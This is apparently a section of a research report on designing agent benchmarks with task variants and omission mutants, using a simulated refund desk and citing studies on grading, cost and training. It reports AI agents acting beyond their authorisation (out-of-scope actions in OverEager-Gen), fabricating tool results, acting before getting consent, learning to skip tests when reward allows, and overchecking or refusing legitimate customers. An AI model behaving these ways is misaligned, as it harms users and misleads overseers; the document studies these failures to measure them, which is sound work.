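| Disclose a fee | The customer keeps the lamp after hearing about the fee | Did the agent state the fee before paying? |
| Get consent | The customer refuses when asked | Did the customer agree before the refund? |
| Give an address for written confirmation | The customer sends the letter only if the agent gave the address | Did the agent give the correct address? |
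| Confirm ownership before opening bank details | None | Did the ownership check come first? |
| Make no unsupported promises | None that reliably reveals the promise | Does any message promise something the records don't support? |

Two versions of the task can test whether the agent discloses the fee. In one, the scripted customer accepts the fee, and the agent should pay. In the other, the customer would rather keep the lamp, and the agent should pay nothing. An agent that never mentions the fee pays in both versions, so the grader can fail it on the second by checking only the final database. The two versions work like a state pair, except that they differ in the customer's preference. The customer must not reveal this preference until the agent mentions the fee, or the agent could pass without disclosing the fee.

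Existing simulated customers usually can't do this. Li and colleagues describe the ThinkingBox customer as cooperative, with a fixed objective and facts to reveal when asked. The *CXBench* customer confirms a draft if its fields match the facts and doesn't judge whether the agent followed the procedure, so a missing legal notice never affects the reply. The benchmark's normal mode also hides failures to get consent, because its software won't submit a request that the customer hasn't confirmed. Like a refund tool that rejects late orders, this restriction makes sense if the live system has the same control.

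A reaction is weaker evidence about timing. If an agent pays first, mentions the fee afterwards and reverses the payment when the customer objects, the final balance may still be correct. In NFTBench, final-state grading missed all 13 faulty runs in which the agent similarly acted before asking the user. A trajectory rule can catch this error by requiring the customer to agree before the agent pays.

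The grader needs a judge model where wording matters, but a narrow question leaves the judge less room for error. "Does the reply state that the hotel can't guarantee the room?" is easier to answer consistently than "Did the agent handle the request properly?" As with any other judge, the designer can test the question on pairs of runs that are identical except that one omits the disclosure. If the judge gives both runs the same answer, it didn't detect the omission.

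### Making graders stricter without rejecting correct runs

Mutation can also reveal what a grader misses, so that the grader can be repaired. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a program has to give a database password to another program that accepts only text, so the correct repair converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed. A new test with a numerical password caught them. With the original password, as with the valid lamp order, omitting the conversion did not change the result.

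A language model first wrote new tests, including some for relevant code that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote plausible but wrong repairs that passed the original tests. If a wrong repair also passed the new tests, the model wrote another test to reject it. The expanded tests rejected at least one previously accepted repair in 251 of the 500 tasks. Across 30 leading agents, they rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted repairs (20%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

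Adding tests aimed at wrong repairs helped more than increasing coverage. The first batch of new tests showed that accepted repairs were wrong in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that hadn't run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at wrong repairs raised it to 251. This fits the earlier finding that a test can exercise an instruction without detecting a mistake in following it.

But some of the new tests required details specific to the developers' own repair. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with such tests, even though the system had a step meant to remove requirements that weren't in the task, such as an exact error message. They corrected the 53 tasks before calculating the results above. Without those tasks, the expanded tests still reject 1,683 repairs (15%), so most of the effect doesn't depend on the corrected tests.

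The risk is real because correct solutions often differ. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct repairs in which 45 differed in their code from the developers' versions, and some of those changed a different part of the program. At the refund desk, a grader copied from the reference run might similarly reject an agent that writes a different handover note or reads the policy before the order.

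This problem is worse when an agent writes the grader. In VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instruction and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked them to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject the rest. They tested these graders on 4,993 hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Among the nine models the researchers analysed further, 88% to 96% of the rejections of valid solutions came from graders that rejected every solution to their task.

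A grader that rejects everything catches all the omission mutants, just as the 8B judge caught nearly all the injected faults. Yin and colleagues therefore use a score that adds the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected and subtracts 100, so a grader that rejects everything scores zero. In the common test setup, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.

One of its graders, for a banking task, had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup of the customer's earlier disputes. The grader rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup. Astra had tried the grader on a solution of its own, which didn't use the lookup, but the grader never accepted that one either. In other tasks, the agents' own solutions passed because they happened to satisfy the same unjustified restriction, so more tests of that kind wouldn't have revealed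 the mistake.

The designer of a refund desk benchmark should therefore test the grader on correct runs that take different routes, alongside the reference run and the omission mutants. One run might make the four checks in a different order, another might repeat a lookup after an error, and a third might read an extra record that the policy permits. These correct runs should all pass. If one fails, the designer should find the instruction that justifies the failure or remove the grading rule that caused it.

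## What the variants cost to build and run

To build a variant, a designer changes the starting state, works out the correct ending, scripts the reference run and the mutants, and has people review the result. The designer does this once per variant, but running costs recur because every new agent tested on the benchmark has to attempt every variant.

### The run budget

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks like the refund desk, each with four required checks. Five variants per task are enough: the valid case and four cases with one defect each. With three runs of each variant and ten models, the total is

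$$100 \times 5 \times 3 \times 10 = 15{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

Without the variants, it would be 3,000.

The cost of running the variants depends mostly on how long each run takes. NFTBench runs are short, usually about ten tool calls. For the 12 models whose fees Wang and colleagues report, a run cost 7 cents on average, ranging from under a cent to 39 cents for Claude Opus 5.5. The simulated workdays in CoworkerBench are longer. Barres and colleagues report costs for 20 combinations of model and reasoning effort, from 6 cents a run for DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort to $7.54 for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. The average is $1.57. At these averages, 3,000 runs would cost about $210 on NFTBench or $4,700 on CoworkerBench, and 15,000 runs would cost about $1,050 or $23,600.

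The CoworkerBench figures exclude the cost of the models that play the colleagues and grade the runs, and a refund desk would add the cost of a simulated customer. The 6,000 CoworkerBench runs took 1,967 hours of agent time and 1,708 hours of grading, so 15,000 similar runs would take about 4,900 hours of agent time and 4,300 hours of grading. Many runs can be done in parallel, and comparing databases instead of using a model to grade avoids nearly all of the grading time.

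### What the extra runs buy

Suppose an agent skips a check in a share $q$ of its runs, and the check is decisive in a share $f$ of the tasks. Skipping the check fails a run only if the check is decisive there, so the agent's expected score falls by

$$q \times f$$

This assumes that the agent would have passed if it had run the check, and that it skips the check equally often whether or not skipping it changes the result. The second assumption is reasonable if the agent can only find out which case it is in by running the check.

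If the agent skips the check in 30% of runs, its score falls by 1.5 points when skipping it changes the result in 5% of tasks, and by 15 points when skipping it changes the result in 50%. A fall of 1.5 points would be too small to distinguish from noise. For the best agent on CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the 95% interval is about seven points either side of its score, even with three runs on each of 100 tasks.

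With five variants per task, each check is decisive in one variant out of five, so an agent that skips a check in 30% of runs loses six points overall. The date check is decisive in every variant with late orders, so skipping it at the same rate lowers the agent's score on those variants by 30 points. Reporting the pass rate for each kind of defect therefore makes the benchmark much more sensitive to skipped checks without extra runs.

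### How many decisive runs are enough

A benchmark can also miss a skipped check because the agent happened not to skip it in the few runs where it mattered. If the agent skips with probability $q$ in each decisive run, the probability of seeing at least one omission in $n$ runs is $1-(1-q)^n$. For this to be at least 95%,

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Skip rate | Decisive runs needed |
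|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

By the same calculation, if an agent makes the check in all 59 decisive runs, the designer can be 95% confident that it skips the check less than 5% of the time. Measuring the skip rate precisely takes many more runs, because a single omission in 59 is consistent with any rate from under 0.1% to about 9%.

The formula assumes the runs are independent and the agent is equally likely to skip the check in each. Repeated runs of one task break this assumption, because an agent that skips a check once is more likely to skip it again in the same situation. On CoworkerBench, the best agent got the same result in two runs of the same task 77% of the time, compared with the 57% expected by chance.

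The budget above includes 300 decisive runs per check for each model. Even if the three runs of each variant always agreed, the 300 runs would still cover 100 separate tasks, more than the 59 needed for a 5% skip rate. But separate tasks can also be nearly alike. NFTBench's 45 test pairs come from 15 templates, so Wang and colleagues resample whole templates to calculate the uncertainty in its scores.

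### Construction labour

CoworkerBench is an example of how much work a carefully checked benchmark can take. Coding agents generated 3,354 tasks, and an automatic filter for quality, diversity and difficulty passed 510 of them to the researchers. The researchers revised the most promising over at least two weeks and accepted 100, or 3% of those generated. Each accepted task needed votes from two researchers. While building the benchmark, the team ran four models on the tasks a total of 57,211 times, nearly ten times the number of runs in the final evaluation.

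Two people then read nearly every task along with sample runs. Next, an AI agent audited the tasks and reported 448 possible defects, 367 in the tasks and the rest in the platform. A separate team confirmed 209 of the 367, and the researchers fixed those. Finally, 54 professionals attempted some of the workdays and were paid $100 a day plus a bonus of up to $50. The 254 workdays included in the results cost at least $25,400, while fees for running the agents in all 6,000 evaluation runs came to about $9,400.

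Variants of existing tasks should take less work than new ones. Barres and colleagues had to invent 100 different situations, and they kept only tasks that at least one of the four models had failed. The designer of a variant changes one fact in a situation that already works and can use a script to show that skipping the check changes the result, so no agent has to fail the task first. NFTBench reused its designs in this way to build 376 synthetic tasks from 98 templates.

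Building the variants also depends on whether the designer can change the facts. For the NFTBench tasks that use real contracts, Wang and colleagues started with 141 candidates and kept 21. They dropped 38 because of licence problems or code that didn't match its published source, 50 because the contracts depended on other contracts, and 32 because they couldn't set up the states they needed on a local copy. A company that wants to test its own refund system may face the same obstacle if it can't create a late or already refunded order in a test copy.

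After scripts confirm that a task works, people still have to judge whether its expected ending is right. The first reviewer of NFTBench's test tasks accepted 194 of the 213 expected endings, was unsure of 18 and rejected one. Doubts about the instructions and reference runs brought the number of tasks with concerns to the 54 mentioned earlier, but none of the expected endings changed.

That is mild evidence that the automatic tests worked well, though someone with a stake in the benchmark made the final rulings. It also shows that resolving doubts takes time even when it changes nothing. The 297 development and validation tasks had no such human review.

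### Cheaper tests before any agent runs

The easiest way to save money is to run all the scripted mutants before any agents. At 25 scripted runs per refund task, 100 tasks need 2,500 runs. The scripts take time to write, but running them incurs no model fees unless a model plays the customer or grades the result. If a variant with the wrong target state isn't caught, it wastes 30 agent runs, three for each of the ten models, and distorts every score.

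If the mutants do need a model, the designer could run only some of the combinations of mutant and variant. Each task has 20. Four of them test whether a variant catches the omission it was built for, and the designer should always run those. The other 16 mainly reveal accidental changes. If the designer samples a quarter of those 16, a mistake that shows up in only one of them will go unnoticed three times out of four.

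### Fewer agent runs

The next table compares ways of spending the agent budget, assuming that every task has the same four checks.

| Plan | Runs for ten models | Decisive runs per check for each model | Cost at $0.07 a run | Cost at $1.57 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid order only, three runs | 3,000 | 0 | $210 | $4,700 |
| All five variants, three runs | 15,000 | 300 | $1,050 | $23,600 |
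| All five variants, one run | 5,000 | 100 | $350 | $7,900 |
| Valid order and one defect, three runs | 6,000 | 75 | $420 | $9,400 |

Running each variant once is the most efficient way to find omissions, because every decisive run comes from a different task. However, single runs don't measure consistency, which can matter a lot. On CoworkerBench, the best agent solved 84% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 50% all three times.

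The last plan gives each task one defect and rotates the four defects across the tasks, so each check is decisive in 25 tasks. At three runs per task, that gives 75 decisive runs per check, enough to detect a 5% skip rate if the runs are independent. If the three runs of a task always agreed, the 75 would count as only 25, and the chance of detecting that skip rate would fall to 72%. The designer also can't compare how one agent handles all four defects in the same task.

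Putting several defects into one order would save runs too, but the defects would mask one another. A safer way to combine conditions is to have the customer ask about several orders in one conversation, each with at most one defect. The grader should score each request separately. An agent that handles 95% of requests correctly would get every request right in only 77% of five-request conversations if its mistakes were independent, and a single pass or fail wouldn't show which check it had skipped. Even with separate scores, finding a problem with the first order might make the agent more careful with the rest.

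Lower reasoning effort reduces the cost of each run. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $1.05 a run on CoworkerBench at low effort, a seventh of its cost at maximum effort. But effort also affects how often agents skip checks, which the variants are meant to measure. Across the nine models that Barres and colleagues ran at two effort levels, acting without checking caused 1.8 failures per 100 graded requirements at the lower level and 1.3 at the higher. A benchmark run at low effort may therefore overstate how often the agent skips checks at the setting a company uses.

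### Stopping early

Some agents skip a check so often that a few runs are enough to show it. AgentAssay, which tests whether an update has made an agent worse, uses a method called Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop. After each run, the tester calculates how much better one hypothesis explains the results so far than another does. For a required check, the two hypotheses might be that the agent skips it 10% of the time or 1% of the time. After $k$ omissions in $n$ decisive runs, the ratio of their likelihoods is

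$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{0.10}{0.01}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.90}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}$$

The tester stops and accepts the 10% hypothesis when $\Lambda$ reaches 19, or the 1% hypothesis when it falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of either error at about 5%. Two omissions in the first 19 runs are enough to accept the 10% hypothesis, and 31 runs without an omission are enough to accept the 1% hypothesis. An agent that skips the check in 30% of runs would skip it for the second time after about seven runs on average.

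Bhardwaj reports that this kind of stopping cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments, but elsewhere gives a figure of about 50%. The estimate of the skip rate is less precise, however, and the number of runs differs between models. The tasks should also come in random order, or the verdict will depend on the first few.

AgentAssay can save more by adjusting the number of runs to how much the agent's behaviour varies. Bhardwaj says stable agents then need four to seven times fewer runs. However, this risks missing rare omissions. An agent that skips a check 5% of the time has a 60% chance of performing the check in all of its first ten runs, so it can look stable.

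Another method summarises each run as a "behavioural fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used. In Bhardwaj's experiments, fingerprints detected changes with 86% probability where pass-or-fail results detected none. If an update made an agent stop opening the refund record, the agent's fingerprint could change even on valid orders. The comparison wouldn't show whether the missing lookup was required, so someone would have to read the runs.

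AgentAssay can also run several kinds of test on recorded runs, with no new agent fees. A recording of a valid order can show that the agent never read the date, but finding out what the agent would have done with a late order requires a new run in the changed environment.

The potential savings depend on what each run costs. Bhardwaj estimates $25,000 to $75,000 for one round of testing, based on 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each and $5 to $15 a run. Most CoworkerBench runs cost much less than that, and the 7,605 runs in the AgentAssay experiments cost $227, or about 3 cents each. With short tasks and cheap models, running the full set may be simpler than designing a stopping rule.

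### Restarting from a saved state

Variants of the same task often begin identically, so a designer could save a run partway through and restart it from there with different facts. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses restarts to test whether one model can find and fix another's mistake. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. When an agent fails, a second model picks one step and proposes a different action. The software replays the recorded actions up to that step, confirms that every tool reply is identical to the original, and substitutes the new action. The original agent then continues on its own in five separate runs.

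As a control, the software also restarts the run at the same step with the agent's original action, because restarted agents often do better by chance. The failed runs came from tasks that the agents had failed repeatedly, yet agents succeeded in 28% of restarts from a random step without any correction. Canale and Soulis tested whether each run's outcome stayed the same when they restarted it, and kept only 103 of 143 candidates. A designer who restarts a refund run with a changed fact should also restart it with the facts unchanged and compare the results.

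The restart has to come before the agent first sees the fact that changes. If the agent has already read that the order is 12 days old, the designer can't restart it with an order that is 45 days old, because the agent's history would contradict the database. When an agent opens the order record early, little of its run can be reused for the ownership and date checks. Agents often read the refund record last, so the check for an earlier refund lets the designer reuse the most.

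Even then, the saving is smaller than the share of steps skipped. A model normally rereads the whole conversation at each step, so it reads more text at later steps. If the conversation starts short and grows evenly, skipping the first half of the steps cuts the text the model has to read by only about a quarter.

Ten continuations of one saved run also aren't independent, because they share everything the agent did before the restart, including any plan to skip the check. They therefore can't count as ten of the 59 runs in the earlier calculation. Each model needs its own saved runs, or it would be continuing from another model's decisions. The designer must also be able to restore the environment exactly, which rules out tests that depend on live outside services. Restarting is most useful for studying how an agent behaves at one decision, while complete runs are still needed to measure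 how often it skips the check.

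## What the variants cannot detect

### Requirements nobody listed

The variants test only the checks on the designer's list, however many runs the budget allows. Suppose the policy says refunds go back to the card the customer paid with, and experienced staff know to confirm first that the card is still open. If nobody lists that confirmation as a required check, it gets no omission mutant and no variant. The share of decisive checks can then reach 100% even if the agent sends refunds to closed cards.

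Using two independent methods to list the facts an action depends on reduces the risk of missing one. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMV-Guard, a program that intervenes when an agent is about to act on stored information, such as an address from an earlier session. It decides whether the agent should recheck the information, go ahead or decline. A language model proposes some of the facts the action depends on, and a set of rules derives others from the tools' documented requirements. On three kinds of unfamiliar cases, the two methods together found 92% to 96% of the facts that mattered. AMV-Guard still let a harmful action through in 8% to 15% of those cases, and no later step can recover a fact that both methods missed.

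The designer can also look for missing checks with a script that takes the valid lamp order and changes one field at a time in every record the agent can read. For each change, someone who knows the business says whether the refund should still go ahead. If changing a field changes the answer but no listed check covers that field, the list is incomplete. This method won't reveal facts that the test database lacks, such as whether a card is open, so the designer should also read complaints and reversed refunds from the live desk. Some limits may be impossible to list in advance. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that OverEager-Gen covers only limits on the agent's authority that someone can write down before the run.

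### Passing without the named check

An agent can also skip the check and still reach the right result if it learns the decisive fact elsewhere. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plants four kinds of false information in tool replies from τ-bench's retail and airline domains and identifies what could refute each. The outbound flight can contradict a return date that is too early in the same reply. A wrong option on an ordered item conflicts with the product record, which the agent may already have opened for another purpose. When a tool reports a flight change that it never saved, the agent can find out only by rereading the reservation.

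Whether the agent saw the contrary evidence in time depended on its route. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of those runs and afterwards in the other 27. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that the agent ignored evidence it had read. The agent can also pass without making the named check.

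The remedy is to log when the decisive fact first reaches the agent and from which source. He et al. count an observation as contrary evidence only if its source is at least as authoritative as the false reply and the planted fault hasn't altered it. The observation must also concern the same item at the relevant time and be enough to contradict the false claim. By a similar standard, a "refunded" mark in the shop's order record would count, but the customer's recollection would not.

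Guessing from other clues is harder to detect. An agent that ignores the starting state can pass at most a quarter of state pairs on average, but that limit assumes nothing else reveals the correct ending. If every late order came from one template with unusually high prices, an agent could learn to decline expensive orders without checking whether they are late. The designer can test for this by asking a model to predict the correct ending from everything except the decisive fact. If there are no other clues, the model should be right about half the time on a balanced set of pairs.

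An agent may invent the result of a lookup. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measures fabrication in runs with no tool calls. Comparing the agent's claims with its call log would expose such fabrication.

### Omissions that interact

Deleting one check at a time can miss two omissions that cancel out. Suppose the agent must subtract a $12 restocking fee from the refund and add a $12 credit for late delivery. The correct refund on the $80 lamp is still $80. An agent that skips only the fee refunds $92, and one that skips only the credit refunds $68. Both checks are therefore decisive, but an agent that skips both refunds $80 and passes.

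Changing the credit to $7 solves the problem. The correct refund is now $75, and the three careless agents pay $87, $68 and $80. Designers should choose amounts so that every combination of skipped checks gives a different total. They should also run one mutant that skips every check, which takes little effort and would have exposed the original mistake.

The opposite problem arises when skipping either of two checks alone doesn't change the result but skipping both does, as with the two sources for the restocking fee at Mohammadi's support desk. Ten checks form 45 pairs, but the designer doesn't have to test them all. In evaluating AMV-Guard, Wang and colleagues changed facts one at a time and then tested pairs in which neither change alone had affected the outcome.

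Such combinations also affect an agent's choice of checks. At one setting, AMV-Guard carried out 17% of the safe actions when it evaluated each check separately, because a single check often couldn't change its decision. When it could plan two checks ahead, it carried out all the safe actions. Larger combinations remain a gap, since ten checks also form 120 groups of three.

### Whether deleted checks resemble real lapses

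An omission mutant skips one check and does everything else correctly, but real agents make other kinds of mistakes. Mohammadi injected a refund without an eligibility check, an error that never occurred in the real runs. Kim and Lee's agents often inspected the wrong sensor. In one OverEager-Gen cleanup task, an agent using GLM-4.6 set off four traps, while the scripted overeager agent had set off only two in an early version.

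Software testers have long debated whether mutants can stand in for real faults. Andrews (2005) found that mutants generated by fixed rules resembled real faults, while faults people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) argued in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that the size of the test suite explained much of the correlation that René Just and colleagues had reported in 2014. A larger suite kills more mutants and finds more real faults because it contains more tests. When they held size constant, the correlations were weak in both C and Java programs, and fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Yet the suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

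For agent benchmarks, this suggests using the share of decisive checks to choose the next variant, but being cautious about using it to rank benchmarks of different sizes. The case for omission mutants is also somewhat stronger than the software evidence implies. If an order is late, any agent that skips the date check and pays will fail, even if it otherwise differs from the scripted mutant. Omission mutants are a more doubtful guide to lapses that no deletion imitates, such as reading the wrong customer's order or checking the date after paying.

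How mutants are made also affects how realistic they are. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) says that standard mutants may contain too many simple errors in arithmetic and logic. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) says that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are. Making one mutant per check introduces a similar bias, because agents probably skip some checks far more often than others.

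*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared two ways of making faulty neural networks. Networks trained on damaged data or with a damaged training program resembled real faults more closely than networks edited after training. But the networks with damaged training took far longer to make, and real faults often combined several problems.

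A rough equivalent for agents would be to remove the instruction to make a check and let a real agent attempt the task. The runs would cost money and someone would have to sort them, but the lapses would come from the agent itself. A language model could also generate the mutants. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) finds that a model trained on earlier faults can produce errors that would otherwise each need a special rule, though it may also change several things at once or replace too much of the program. The best starting point is probably runs that reviewers have already marked as faulty, because each new kind of lapse the reviewers find can become a scripted mutant.

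### Failing conditions are rarer in deployment

The order is invalid in four of the refund desk's five variants but, under the earlier illustration's assumption, in only 4% of live requests. A failure rate averaged over the variants therefore doesn't estimate the risk in deployment.

To estimate that risk, the designer weights each variant's failure rate by how often its starting state occurs in live requests. If $w_s$ is the share of live requests in state $s$ and $f_s$ is the agent's failure rate there, the expected failure rate is

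$$\sum_s w_s f_s$$

The table applies this to an imaginary agent and 10,000 live requests.

| State | Failure rate on the variant | Live requests | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid order | 2% | 9,600 | 192 |
| Late order | 30% | 250 | 75 |
| Final-sale item | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Already refunded | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| Another customer's order | 10% | 10 | 1 |

The agent's failure rate is 14.4% when all five variants count equally, but 2.9% on live requests. In two-thirds of the live failures, the agent turns away a legitimate customer, a problem that barely shows in the equally weighted rate. If wrong payments cost more than wrong refusals, the designer can multiply each row by the average loss.

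The frequencies are hard to find. A desk that never checked for earlier refunds won't have recorded how often they occurred, so its logs may undercount invalid orders. The designer should make all four checks on a random sample of past requests. Rare conditions need a large sample. If one request in 1,000 involves another customer's order, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such request. The designer should also record orders with several defects, which the five variants leave out, and repeat the sampling regularly because the frequencies may change.

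Reweighting also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the benchmark as in deployment. An agent that starts each run afresh can't tell that most of the other test orders were invalid. But if it keeps a memory between sessions or handles several orders in one conversation, it may see many invalid orders and start checking more carefully than it would in deployment. A developer could cause the same effect by adjusting the agent's instructions on the benchmark. The designer can test for this by running the agent on a long sequence of orders with a realistic share of invalid ones, then comparing its lookups with those in the benchmark.

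### Wording that gives away the hazard

The text of a task can also make an agent more careful than usual. Qu and colleagues tested this on 76 OverEager-Gen scenarios. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except that one contained a section stating what the user had authorised. The coding product Claude Code attempted both versions with three models. Removing the section raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

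The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the files and the traps. With GLM-4.6, the rate was only 2.6 percentage points higher when the prompt stated no boundary than when it stated one explicitly, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect. They had chosen the 76 scenarios by hand and regard the larger figure as an upper limit for sensitive cases. Results on that smaller set also varied widely between runs. With MiniMax and no statement of scope, the rate was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another.

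Even so, a variant should not contain hints about its hazard. If only the already refunded order comes with a reminder to watch for duplicate payments, the designer is measuring how the agent responds to the reminder. Names in the data can have the same effect, such as a test customer called "Duplicate Refund" or a field called `trap_order`. The policy should still state the required checks, since the agent can't be blamed for missing a rule it never received. The wording should be the same in every variant, and the checks should appear in the same place as in the live system.

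### Checking too much

When most test orders are invalid, an agent loses little by checking everything it can. Real checks can take time, cost money or expose private data, and a benchmark that ignores these drawbacks will favour slow and intrusive agents.

Decision theory offers a way to say when a check is worth making. The value of information is the amount by which a check is expected to improve the decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the condition is false, $\theta$ the loss from paying in that case, $\kappa$ the cost of handing the request to a human, and $c$ the cost of the check. Without the check, the agent can pay, with an expected loss of $p\theta$, or hand the case over at a cost of $\kappa$. With a perfectly reliable check, it hands over only the invalid orders, at an expected cost of $p\kappa$. The net value of the check is therefore

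$$\min(p\theta,\kappa)-p\kappa-c$$

Suppose 2.5% of orders are late, and a handover costs $4. A date check is then worth 2.5 cents on a $5 order, $1.90 on an $80 order and $3.90 on an $800 order, before subtracting the cost of the check. A database lookup that costs a fraction of a cent makes sense for all three, but a $3 phone call to the customer makes sense only for the $800 order. Wang and colleagues also show that if a check is sometimes wrong and the possible loss is large enough, the best choice is to decline without checking, because even a favourable result wouldn't make it safe to act.

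The policy's author can use this calculation to decide which checks to require, and the designer can use it to decide which extra checks to count as waste. An agent can't use it to justify skipping a required check.

AMV-Guard uses this kind of calculation. On ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone and messaging tools, checking everything had an average checking cost of 1.98 units and allowed a harmful action in 24% of cases. AMV-Guard averaged 1.22 units, allowed no harmful actions, and still carried out every action that was safe as first proposed. It could decline to act when no reliable check was available, which probably explains some of the difference. On AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, checking everything reduced harmful actions from 19% to 6% but cut task success from 35.5% to 11%. AMV-Guard allowed harmful actions in 8% of cases and completed 28% of tasks.

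Looking can also remove an option. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 small puzzles in which an agent reads records and then travels back in time to change the past, but cannot change anything it has already seen. In one puzzle, a dance can happen only if someone loaded a dragon head onto a van. If the agent looks at a photo and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer go back and load it. Looking first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

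In the 30 puzzles with a record that is harmful to read, an agent that reads everything succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 66% for one that reads nothing and 90% for the best strategy. In another 15, the agent needs one particular record, and reading everything or reading nothing succeeds only about half the time. Of five models tested, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record least often, in 4% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini most often, in 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56%.

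The rule is artificial, but some real checks have similar effects. A laboratory test may use up the only sample, and an agent that has opened a stranger's bank details can't undo the disclosure.

Zhang also found that adding the same general warning to every record, including the harmless ones, cut the share of runs in which Sonnet read the harmful record from 56% to 1%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the share fell from 28% to 3%. The warning didn't say which record to avoid. Even a uniform reminder can therefore make agents look more careful than they would be in a live system without one.

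Telling agents to check less can make them skip necessary checks as well as unnecessary ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) tested models on tasks ranging from easy sums to problems they could hardly ever solve without a tool. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, models also skipped calls they needed. For each call saved, Qwen3-4B lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Both models are older, and their tools did calculations and supplied facts, so the figures may not apply to required checks.

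A benchmark can detect unnecessary checks by including tasks where an optional check costs money. The refund desk might offer a $3 identity report that the policy requires only for orders above $500. An agent that buys the report when refunding an $80 lamp leaves a charge in the database that the grader can count. For free lookups, the designer can report the average number per valid order alongside paired success, without failing agents for an occasional extra one.

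### Whether training on variants teaches checking

Training an agent on these variants will probably raise its score. The agent may have learned to find out what it needs before acting, or it may have learned only to open the refund record whenever someone asks for a refund. Little direct evidence shows which is more likely.

Training can reduce checking. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports that in one setup, agents ran tests an average of 2.87 times per run early in the first pass through the training tasks, but only 1.58 times early in the second. The average fell by 44% in another setup and by 57% in a third, even though the third had tools and reminders meant to encourage checking. Each setup was trained only once, and the cause is unknown. One possible reason is that agents can often earn the reward without running the tests, just as they can pass a valid order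 without reading its date.

Variants can make the reward depend on the information instead. *EnvLunch* (2026) trains agents to work out which operations on a dataset produced a given result. The agent's answer must also give the right result on two or three altered copies of the data, so an answer that works only on the original earns no reward. This removes one shortcut in training, but it doesn't show that the agent will check more elsewhere.

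The most encouraging result comes from *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a model to judge other agents' work. The judge can inspect a live computer environment before deciding whether an agent has finished its task. On two benchmarks that were not used in training, its two versions ranked first and second, ahead of every untrained judge tested. The strategy of looking for evidence therefore carried over to new environments, although the judge had inspection tools built for each one. Learning to check is also easier when checking is the whole job than when an agent must also serve a customer who is waiting for a refund.

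Errors in the variants could weaken training too. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) trains agents by replaying decisions about whether to look for more evidence. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, its method beat a comparison method by 3.9 points. Corrupting 20% of the training verdicts reduced that advantage to 0.1 points. A variant with the wrong target state would corrupt training in a similar way, so designers should run the reference procedure on every variant before both training and testing.

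To find out what an agent has learned, the developer should hold back whole checks from training, not just individual tasks. For example, the agent could train on orders that are late or belong to another customer, then be tested on final-sale items, earlier refunds and a different job such as changing hotel bookings. If it improves only on ownership and dates, it has learned those two checks. Both sets need valid orders, because an agent that had only learned to refuse more often would also do better on every kind of invalid order.
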